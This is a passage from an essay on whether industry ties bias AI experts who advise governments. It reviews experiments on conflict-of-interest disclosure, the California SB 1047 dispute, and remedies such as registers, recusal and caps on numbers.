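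Selection is hard to separate from the other effects of a tie, as the studies of FDA advisers showed. DellaVigna and Hermle (2014), in *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, separated them for film reviews. News Corp owned both the Wall Street Journal and 20th Century Fox, so a favourable review of a Fox film could reflect the owner's interest or the reviewer's taste. After matching on reported preferences, they found no evidence that News Corp's outlets favoured Fox films, or that Time Warner's outlets favoured Warner Bros. films. A tie therefore does not always bias judgment, though readers can rarely check a forecast about AI as easily as they can check a review by watching the film.

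Studies that count votes, such as those of FDA committees, record only how experts answered the question put to them. They cannot detect whether confidentiality limits led experts to leave something out, or whether the range of questions studied had been narrowed.

### Judging from one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside a partisan role when they have a reason to be accurate. In one experiment, 112 people in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each valued the company, and their advisers either endorsed the valuation or suggested changes.

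The experimenter then asked each adviser for a private estimate that was as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that.

The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers realised that their role had affected their estimates, but underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, but their estimates were at least $2.9 million above the professors' figure. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

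In these private estimates, advisers paid a flat $9 did not differ significantly from those whose pay depended on the price. A further experiment, in which every adviser received the flat fee, still produced a gap of about $5 million. Working for one side seems to have been enough to shift the estimates. If so, an unpaid seat on a company's advisory board may also sway a professor, and a declaration limited to payments would omit it.

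The researchers assigned the roles, so selection cannot explain the gap. This is a big advantage over the medical studies, but the setting was artificial. Most of the advisers were in their twenties, with a few dollars at stake and no professional reputation to protect. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors, and the effect was smaller. Auditors approved a company's accounting 29% of the time when told that the company had hired them, and 21% when told that an outside investor had.

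In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" because professionals often do not notice how far a conflict has compromised them. An expert who says that a tie has made no difference may be sincere, and may be right, but the statement is weak evidence.

The 2010 experiment also bears on the fear of losing income. One group of advisers knew that their client could reward them afterwards with up to $10 of future business. About 56% of them urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with 28% of those on a flat fee, but their private estimates were not significantly different from the other groups'. Advisers who feared losing a client would show roughly this pattern, with public advice moving further than private belief. Each group had only about 19 advisers, so the result is suggestive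 at best.

### Advice about jars of coins

Disclosure is the usual response to all of these problems. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on whether it works. In the experiment, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own estimate.

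The listeners always earned more for accuracy. They received $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. The advisers' pay depended on their group:

- Some were paid on the same scale as the listener, so both wanted an accurate estimate.
- The others were paid more the further the listener's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. The listener earned nothing in that case.

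In half of the groups with this conflict, listeners saw it disclosed in bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The results are from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
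| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when they knew the listener had been warned. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may raise their figure because they expect the listener to mark it down (strategic exaggeration), and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning (moral licensing).

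The listeners distrusted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the rise in the adviser's suggestion. The suggestion rose by $4, while the gap between it and the listener's estimate grew by about $2.50. The listeners could not tell how much the adviser was exaggerating, and a number is hard to ignore once seen.

The harm to listeners is less clear than the harm to the advice. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so some exaggeration pushed listeners towards the truth, and with disclosure their average estimate was almost exactly right. They still earned less because their individual guesses were further off, some too high and some too low. The drop in their pay narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the increase in their errors was significant (p < 0.01).

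Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided the problem with the jars. The 261 participants estimated the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser worked with the same listener for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the house-price study that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Both studies found little or no effect on listeners' accuracy, but when Sah pooled them, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

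In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) reran the coin task online and gave listeners advice based on the averages from the original experiment. Listeners who received the more exaggerated advice with a warning made errors 34% larger than those who received the milder advice without one. Because Robertson supplied the advice, the study confirms that listeners cannot undo the extra exaggeration but does not show that advisers will exaggerate.

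### A discount that is too small

Suppose a proposed AI safety rule would cost companies $100 million a year, but a witness with a company tie tells a committee that it would cost $125 million. A legislator who knows about the tie takes 10% off and arrives at $112.5 million, which is closer but still 12.5% too high. The right discount would have been 20%.

In this example, disclosure achieves nothing if the witness responds to it by raising the figure to $139 million, because a 10% discount then brings the legislator back to $125 million. With any higher figure, the legislator would have been better off not knowing about the tie.

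The witness would have to raise the figure by 11% to cancel the benefit of disclosure. After disclosure, advisers raised their figures by 20% in the coin experiment and by 8% in the house-price experiment, so disclosure could plausibly leave a legislator better or worse informed.

Discounting also does harm when the witness is right. If the witness correctly says $100 million, the legislator ends up at $90 million. Robertson found signs that disclosure could hurt listeners when an adviser with a conflict gave unbiased advice.

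### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that a warning about an adviser's conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow the advice even as they trust it less. Participants chose between two dice with a prize for each number. Die A's prizes were better, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred it. Participants could see both lists of prizes, but a stranger recommended one of the dice before they chose. Some advisers would win a prize of their own only if the participant picked die B.

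When the adviser did not disclose a conflict of interest, 42% of choosers picked the worse die, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it. The effect was larger with more valuable prizes (30% without disclosure, 75% with it). Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request, because the listener learns what the adviser stands to lose.

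*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a field experiment on a ferry that produced a similar result. A man asked more than 250 passengers to complete a survey in exchange for either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

The pressure to follow the advice depends on the adviser's presence. In the dice experiments, 53% of choosers picked the worse die when a third party told them of the conflict, compared with 75% when the adviser told them. In another experiment, the share who followed the advice fell from 88% to 50% once choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

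Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. In an experiment with about 450 men, 74% chose surgery for prostate cancer when an actor playing a surgeon admitted to being biased towards it, compared with 65% when he did not. The admission also increased their trust in the surgeon's expertise. A professor who mentions a post at an AI company may gain trust in the same way, and that trust may be justified.

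### When disclosure improves advice

Disclosure can also lead experts to avoid conflicts. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2014), advisers could accept or decline a payment scheme that created a conflict. Without disclosure 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Sah points out that disclosure has this effect only if advisers know about it when they accept the money. A professor who joins a company today is unlikely to be thinking about a disclosure form that a committee might require in three years.

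Disclosure can also improve the advice of people who already have conflicts. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reminds advisers of what others expect of them. Students and other non-experts tended to become more biased after disclosure when they played financial advisers, because they thought self-interest was normal in that job, but less biased when they played medical advisers. Real financial and medical professionals, who are often trained to put clients first, typically became less biased too.

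This is the most hopeful finding for AI policy, since a professor testifying to a legislature probably feels some duty to be candid, which the coin-jar advisers did not have. However, Sah's professionals were advising clients rather than legislators, and a witness who believes the company's success is good for the public may see no conflict between the two.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Experts with ties usually believe what they are saying, so listeners get no such signal.

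### Evidence from real readers and patients

In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, people said a conflict of interest would reduce their trust in a paper by 28% on average. Experts doing their normal work seem to react much less. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. The average rating was 2.74 out of 5 from reviewers who saw the authors' declarations of interests and 2.70 from those who did not. Manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict did no worse when reviewers knew about it. The reviewers thought conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them.

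Researchers may adjust more to disclosures over a longer period. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* used changes in journals' rules that led authors to disclose conflicts for the first time. Other researchers then cited those authors' earlier articles less.

Disclosure had little effect on patients' trust or behaviour in a study at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. The hospital sent some of about 1,900 patients a letter before their appointments, disclosing that their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, found that 57% of the patients sent a letter knew about the relationship afterwards. But the letter group trusted their doctors just as much as other patients did, and missed no more appointments. Of those who remembered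 the letter, 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed effects, according to the studies summarised in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but prescriptions fell for cheap generics as well as branded drugs, so it is unclear whether doctors' decisions improved. The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act, passed in 2010, hardly changed the average payment, and companies then paid more money to fewer doctors.

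### Hearings

Legislators are less able to adjust for a tie than the journal's reviewers, who knew their subject and received the declarations by email. The House disclosure form may go online only after the hearing, and it does not require a witness to name the company. Even a member who reads it in time can't tell how large the interest is or which way it might bias the testimony, and so has no basis for discounting the testimony by 10% rather than 20%.

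The pressure to follow distrusted advice is probably weaker at a hearing than in the dice experiments. Members vote weeks or months later, without the witness watching, and the disclosure form reaches them through the committee. A private briefing is more like the experiments, especially when an official relies on the same adviser year after year and would find it awkward to seem suspicious.

Sah recommends that a third party disclose the conflict, clearly and before the advice, and that listeners get time to think it over in private. A committee chair could do most of this by naming the company and the witness's role in it before the testimony starts. Staff who know about the tie could also find another witness who has none. In Robertson's experiments, disclosure improved listeners' estimates when they also had access to an unbiased adviser, and that access mattered more than anything else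 he tested.

An announcement by the chair would still not reveal what a witness has agreed to keep secret, or which risks nobody has studied because no company would supply the data. Members can ask the witness, on the record, whether any contract limits what they can say. Unstudied risks are harder to learn about, because the witness may not know what research is missing.

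## Is there evidence that ties shift the advice of AI experts?

No published study seems to have matched AI experts' industry ties to the advice they gave officials. Researchers have done this for FDA committees, whose members vote in public, but AI advisers rarely vote. The UN panel publishes a joint report, so outsiders can't tell which member argued for what. The evidence for AI is therefore indirect and consists of a survey of experts' opinions, interviews about how companies influence policy, and a few public disputes in which the experts' ties and positions are on record.

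### Opinions at universities and companies

The American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. Pew compiled a list of 8,377 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, ranging from the research meeting NeurIPS to trade shows, and 12% of them completed the survey. About 66% of respondents worked mainly at a college or university, and 21% at a private company.

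| Opinion | University experts | Company experts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than to harm them personally | 75% | 80% | 5 |

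With roughly 670 university experts and 210 company experts, chance could easily produce gaps of 6 or 7 points. The gap in trust is far too large to be due to chance, the next two gaps are borderline, and the last could be due to chance.

The survey question closest to policy advice was whether the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56% of all the experts worried more that it would not go far enough, but Pew did not publish separate figures for university and company experts on this question. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, although they disagreed sharply about companies.

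Selection could explain much of the disagreement between company and university experts, because people who distrust AI companies are less likely to take jobs at them. Gender would also explain part of it if the company group included a larger share of men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap more than three times as large as the one between company and university experts.

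The survey also doesn't separate out experts with dual affiliations, because Pew classified people by their primary job. A professor who spends one day a week at Google counts as a university expert. Students, who seldom advise governments, made up 40% of the respondents. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since 2024 with a sample that better represents government advisers.

### Interviews about corporate influence

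For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work on AI policy about how companies try to influence it in the United States. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics, think-tank staff and current or former congressional staff. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most. The table shows the channels for which the paper reports a clear count, except one that nobody raised.

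| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, and meet officials in private or at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Release helpful information and withhold the rest | 9 |
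| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or gifts to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies such as standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

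Academic capture is the closest of these to dual affiliation. Interviewees said company money and computing power shape what laboratories study. They also said companies promote academics who already share their views, for example by inviting them onto advisory boards, endowing their professorships or paying for time off teaching. A former congressional staff member described companies supporting people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", which means the companies are selecting experts who already agree with them rather than changing experts' minds.

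The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any policy, and the list they saw may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random and contacted nobody who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI models. Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

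Two interviewees independently mentioned a case that comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the French AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. This is only one case, and O is a politician rather than an academic. His positions may also be consistent, since someone can criticise large American companies and still want lighter rules for a French start-up.

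### California's SB 1047

The best-documented dispute among AI experts with company ties was over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train and to limit any risks they found, according to Fortune (2024). The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. AI safety experts and venture capitalists then argued over the bill, Fortune (2024) reported, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

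Well-known AI researchers took opposite sides. The table lists six of them with the company ties that were easiest to find in 2024, so it may omit shareholdings and small consultancies.

| Person | Position on the bill | Main research post | Company ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Université de Montréal and Mila | Co-founded Element AI, which another company bought |
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | University of Toronto (emeritus) | Worked at Google until 2023 |
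| Dan Hendrycks | For | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Co-founded Gray Swan, but gave up the shares during the debate; advised Elon Musk's company xAI |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Stanford University | Co-founded World Labs; formerly at Google Cloud |
| Andrew Ng | Against | Stanford University (adjunct) | Ran an AI investment fund; on Amazon's board |
| Yann LeCun | Against | New York University | Chief AI scientist at Meta |

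On this record, the three opponents had the closer company ties. That fits the idea that ties make experts resist regulation, but six famous people are not a fair sample, and their opinions could have shaped their ties. Hinton, for example, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

#### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

In an August 2024 commentary for Fortune, Li argued that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, and that its required "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, would discourage people from building on openly released models, on which academic research depends. The magazine described Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" but mentioned neither Stanford nor World Labs, Li's AI start-up.

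The article was influential. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Their letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently, according to Lovely in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Lovely, a critic of the veto, points out that neither these statements nor Fortune mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was one of the bill's leading opponents. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, described Casado, a partner at the firm, as a "particularly forceful voice" against the bill.

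Readers should have been told about World Labs, but Li may not have been responsible for the omission. Publications often write the author descriptions themselves, and World Labs did not formally launch until September, although newspapers had already reported on it. Casper and colleagues found that the web article on evidence-based AI policy that Li co-wrote later that year also omitted the company.

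It is much harder to say whether the company affected Li's argument. World Labs had raised $230 million, so it was unlikely to spend $100 million on training one model soon, and the bill's main duties would probably not have applied to it. Its investors had a clearer interest in the bill's defeat. But Li had been asking the government to fund computing for academics since at least 2020, before World Labs existed, so that part of the argument predates the tie. Lovely calls the claim about the kill switch false, and anyone can check it against the bill's text without knowing what Li owns.

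After the veto, Newsom asked Li to help lead a group of experts who would propose new guardrails. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three months later, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that a new bill, SB 53, enacted the group's recommendations. The bill requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Li, who had opposed Wiener's first bill, helped shape this one, which Newsom signed.

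This history suggests that Li's tie to World Labs didn't lead her to oppose all regulation. But the tie may still have influenced her, because SB 53 places its heaviest duties on much larger companies and leaves out the liability and shutdown provisions she had criticised. Someone with no company could also have preferred that design.

#### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm helped draft SB 1047 and co-sponsored it. Pirate Wires (2024), a publication critical of the bill, reported on 19 July that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools. The article argued that Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply data for the audits the bill would have required.

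Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet its auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, put the value of the shares at about $20 million. Hendrycks had a similar arrangement at xAI, with no shares and a salary of $1 a year, according to TIME.

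Hendrycks kept supporting the bill without the shares, which suggests that they were not the reason for his support. The timing also suggests this, because the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI a year before Gray Swan's launch. The evidence is still limited, because someone who has campaigned publicly for a bill is unlikely to abandon it after selling some shares, whatever the original motive.

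Hendrycks also had a philanthropic tie, which he could not remove by selling shares. According to Pirate Wires, his Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The grants may have gone to people who already shared the foundation's concerns.

### Company advisers who asked for strict rules

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023 and was later published in *Science*, is hard to reconcile with the simple view that company ties lead experts to recommend weak regulation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show that their plans kept risks acceptable,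 give outside auditors deep access from the start of development, and accept legal liability for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. They also asked large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Seven of the 25 authors (28%) declared a past, present or newly accepted role at a company. The last column is a judgment about whether the strictest proposals, which concern the few most powerful models, would have applied to each company.

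| Author | Declared company role | Would the strictest rules have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Clune | Senior research adviser, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Joined Google DeepMind after writing the paper | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | Senior policy adviser, OpenAI, 2018–2023 | Yes |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Chief technology officer, Mobileye | Probably not |
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-founder, Covariant; partner at an investment firm | Probably not |
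| Trevor Darrell | Co-founder, Prompt AI | Probably not |
| Dawn Song | President, Oasis Labs | Probably not |

Clune is the clearest counterexample, because the rules would have imposed costs on a company Clune was advising at the time. Hadfield's role had ended and Dragan's had not begun. The other four had less to lose, since the paper also recommended sparing low-risk uses and small, predictable models from heavy bureaucracy.

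The paper cannot show that ties have no effect, because researchers who disagreed with its proposals would not have signed it, and the authors with ties might have wanted even stricter rules if they had no ties. But it does show that a company role is a poor guide to an expert's position. Song later co-signed the *Science* article that called for strong evidence before far-reaching regulation, while still listing a role at Oasis Labs. The two papers are compatible, but their recommendations would move policy in different directions.

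### Why the direction is hard to predict

AI companies disagreed about SB 1047 almost as much as the academics did. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic, after winning changes to the text, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, supported it (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

An established developer may want the law to require what it already does. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies could avoid new costs this way while forcing competitors to match their practices. A start-up would prefer a high threshold that exempts it, as Mistral did in Europe. A company that releases its models openly has the most to fear from liability for what other people do with them, and from a duty to shut down copies it no longer controls. A company that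 sells safety testing gains customers if the law makes testing compulsory.

Philanthropic ties also make the effect of industry ties harder to measure. A foundation worried about catastrophe would probably favour stricter rules, but its donors may also own shares in AI companies. This overlap has already raised questions about the UN panel. If researchers counted foundation-funded experts as "independent" because no company paid them, they would be comparing one kind of tie with another.

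With so many interests involved, someone can find a motive for almost any position after an expert has taken it. A professor who advises Google could be said to support licensing to keep small rivals out, or to oppose it to save Google money. A useful test therefore requires predicting an expert's position before looking at what the expert said.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could use public documents to test whether ties to a company shift an expert's advice. They would choose proposals that legislatures have debated, such as licensing, incident reporting, liability for misuse, compulsory audits and exemptions for open models. They would record each company's position on each proposal from its letters and lobbying statements, using only documents that predate the expert's advice. They would then measure whether the expert agreed with their own company, rather than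 whether the expert favoured regulation.

The next step would be to collect testimony, consultation responses and policy articles by AI experts in several countries. Two assistants who could not see the experts' names or employers would classify the position in each document, and the researchers would report how often the two agreed. Other researchers would compile the experts' ties, with start and end dates, from CVs, company records and published declarations. They would record shares, salaries, grants and philanthropic funding separately.

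A simple comparison of experts with and without ties would need a fairly large sample. Suppose experts without a tie to a company agree with it 50% of the time and experts with one agree 60% of the time, about the size of the difference among FDA advisers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 385 independent positions in each group. Most experts would comment on several proposals, but one person's positions tend to be correlated. If each expert commented on five proposals, and any two of their positions had a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 170 experts in each group. The handful of academics at the Senate's AI hearings would be far too few.

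Following the same experts over time would be more informative, because it could show whether they moved towards a company's position after it hired them while similar experts without a new tie did not. Researchers could also check proposals in which the company had no stake, where the shift should disappear if the tie caused it. Experts who moved towards the whole industry's view, instead of their own company's, may simply have learned something from working in it.

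Founders and chief scientists would need a separate analysis, because they help decide the company's position and will agree with it almost by definition. The study should also survey the same experts anonymously about the same proposals, to find out whether any are franker about their company in private.

Asking experts for their positions on listed proposals would still not show what they leave out. Researchers could record which risks each expert raised without prompting, then compare experts with and without industry ties who advised on the same bill. Any difference could come from a confidentiality clause or from years of working on other questions, and researchers could tell these apart only if the experts let them see their contracts.

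## Which remedies suit a field where most expertise sits inside companies?

Barring everyone with an industry tie from advising on AI would exclude most of the people who have trained the largest models, but requiring advisers only to declare their ties would leave them free to vote on matters that affect their own money. Medicine, climate science and cancer research have faced milder versions of this problem, and their rules range from published disclosure forms to outright bans. The best rules for AI limit what experts with industry ties may do, and they work only if a government also has some experts of its own.

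### Public declarations

The lightest remedy is to publish what each adviser declares. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, does this in a searchable database and classifies each interest as direct or indirect. Salaries, consultancies and shares are direct interests, while research grants to the expert's institution are indirect. The category determines which work the expert may do, and many restrictions last for three years after the interest ends. A similar classification would help in AI, where company grants are very common and are a poor guide to an expert's personal finances.

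Publishing the forms does not guarantee that officials will act on them. The *D&A Pharma* case was decided in 2024 on the ties of an expert who had worked on a rival product before sitting on an EMA advisory group.

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) withheld the names of the committee advising it on the emergency, saying that this protected members from outside pressure. In 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that makers of flu drugs had paid some of the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance, and that WHO had not published those ties. The report did not show that the money had changed the guidance, but WHO spent months defending its decision-making, which it might have avoided by being more open from the start.

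The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, keeps its authors' conflict-of-interest forms confidential. It adopted its policy on conflicts in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none. An author with a conflict can stay if their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict, but the panel must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Confidentiality protects most authors' privacy, but readers have to trust the committee that checks the forms. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the IPCC's most serious independence problem is political, because governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Declaring authors' interests would not address that problem.

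Declarations require little beyond the time of the staff who check them. On their own they may not improve advice much, because listeners in the disclosure experiments corrected poorly for conflicts. But recusal, caps and waivers all depend on an accurate record of who has which tie. AI advisers should also declare confidentiality agreements, free computing and access to unreleased models, which drug regulators have had less reason to ask about.

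### A register that companies fill in

Experts leave things off their disclosure forms, so the United States also makes companies report. Since 2014 the federal government has published Open Payments, a database in which makers of drugs and medical devices list what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, consulting fees, royalties and research money. They also list doctors' ownership stakes. Doctors can dispute an entry before it is published. Companies file millions of records a year, which is expensive, and the database has not stopped the payments.

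A register would fill the worst gap in the evidence on AI, which is the lack of reliable figures on consulting fees and shares. It would be harder to design than the medical one because there is no official list of AI experts, whereas doctors have licences, so companies know whose payments to report. A workable version might cover anyone who has testified to a legislature or served on an official panel in the past few years, and it would have to include computing credits as well as money.

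Even that register would miss some important funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, so a register of company payments would omit this funding.

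### Recusal and divestment

Britain set stricter terms for two appointees with large interests in AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in June 2023. Matt Clifford, who runs the venture capital firm Entrepreneur First, became the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser in January 2025. Neither is an academic, but a professor with a start-up would raise the same issues.

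The terms come from two Department for Science, Innovation and Technology documents, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* and *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

| Issue | Hogarth | Clifford |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies within the scope of the role | Sell them | Keep most of them, but buy no more and change no holding without permission |
| Government purchasing | Step out where he holds an interest in the company | Step out of every public procurement decision |
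| His own investment firm | Take no part in its decisions on companies within scope | Take no part in its investment decisions, and give it no investment advice, until 10 weeks after the role ends |
| Confidential information | Do not share it with outside interests | Do not share it with anyone he advises or coaches |
| What the public can see | The in-scope companies by name, but not his other shareholdings | 40 direct holdings by name, without values |

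Hogarth sold shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from a stake in Stability AI. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, regardless of what they were worth at the time of sale. This pricing term is stronger than ordinary divestment because it prevents a chair from profiting from a rise in value that the chair's own work might have helped cause.

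The clause can be very expensive for signatories. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Shares worth £10,000 at the first valuation would have been worth roughly £450,000 at the second, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Some public-spirited people will accept that loss, but many would refuse if a government demanded it of every part-time panel member. Founders would find selling harder still, since shares in a private start-up may have no ready buyer. Clifford also agreed to sell his shares in Faculty, and his terms price them at the latest valuation if it is less than a year old.

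Recusal is a much smaller burden on the adviser than selling investments. It works well when a committee discusses one company but badly when the committee discusses a whole industry. Clifford's terms define their scope as AI applications, model training, safety tools, digital skills and computing infrastructure, which covers most of what an AI adviser advises on. His listed holdings included Helsing, a defence AI company, and the San Francisco Compute Company. His terms also required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Applied literally, this rule would have excluded him from much of his job, so the department presumably read it more narrowly. Neither declaration records an occasion on which the adviser stepped aside, so the public cannot see how officials applied the rules.

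### Answering questions without voting

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a WHO body that classifies possible causes of cancer, gives the role of "invited specialist" to experts whose knowledge it needs but who have conflicts of interest. Invited specialists attend its meetings, join the discussions and may write background text on topics such as a substance's production volume. They may not chair a session, write about the cancer data or take part in the final classification.

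This model suits AI well. Someone who has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can explain to a panel what a safety test would involve, how long it would take and where it might fail. The panel can question the expert and then decide without them. Unlike recusal, this arrangement doesn't require experts to leave the room when the discussion turns to a subject they know about.

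The limits apply only to formal roles, though. A persuasive specialist can still shape the discussion, and the FDA research suggests that the experts who speak may matter as much as those who vote. IARC also cannot screen for ties that begin later. For its 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, it gave one scientist the restricted role of invited specialist because the scientist worked part-time for an environmental group. Soon after the meeting, the scientist became a paid consultant to lawyers suing over glyphosate. The classification of glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer did not depend on the scientist's vote, but critics have used the case against the agency ever since.

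### A cap on numbers

Another approach gives some experts with industry ties full membership but caps their number. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested this for the UN panel while governments were still negotiating its form. It proposed a main committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of the same size. The main committee would have no members with ties to industry or civil society, and each working group could have at most three, or 15% to 20% of its members.

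The main committee would have excluded current employees of companies or governments, and anyone earning significant consulting fees from them, but former employees could have joined. Companies would have had a separate advisory council, which could have added footnotes to the annual report if its members agreed unanimously.

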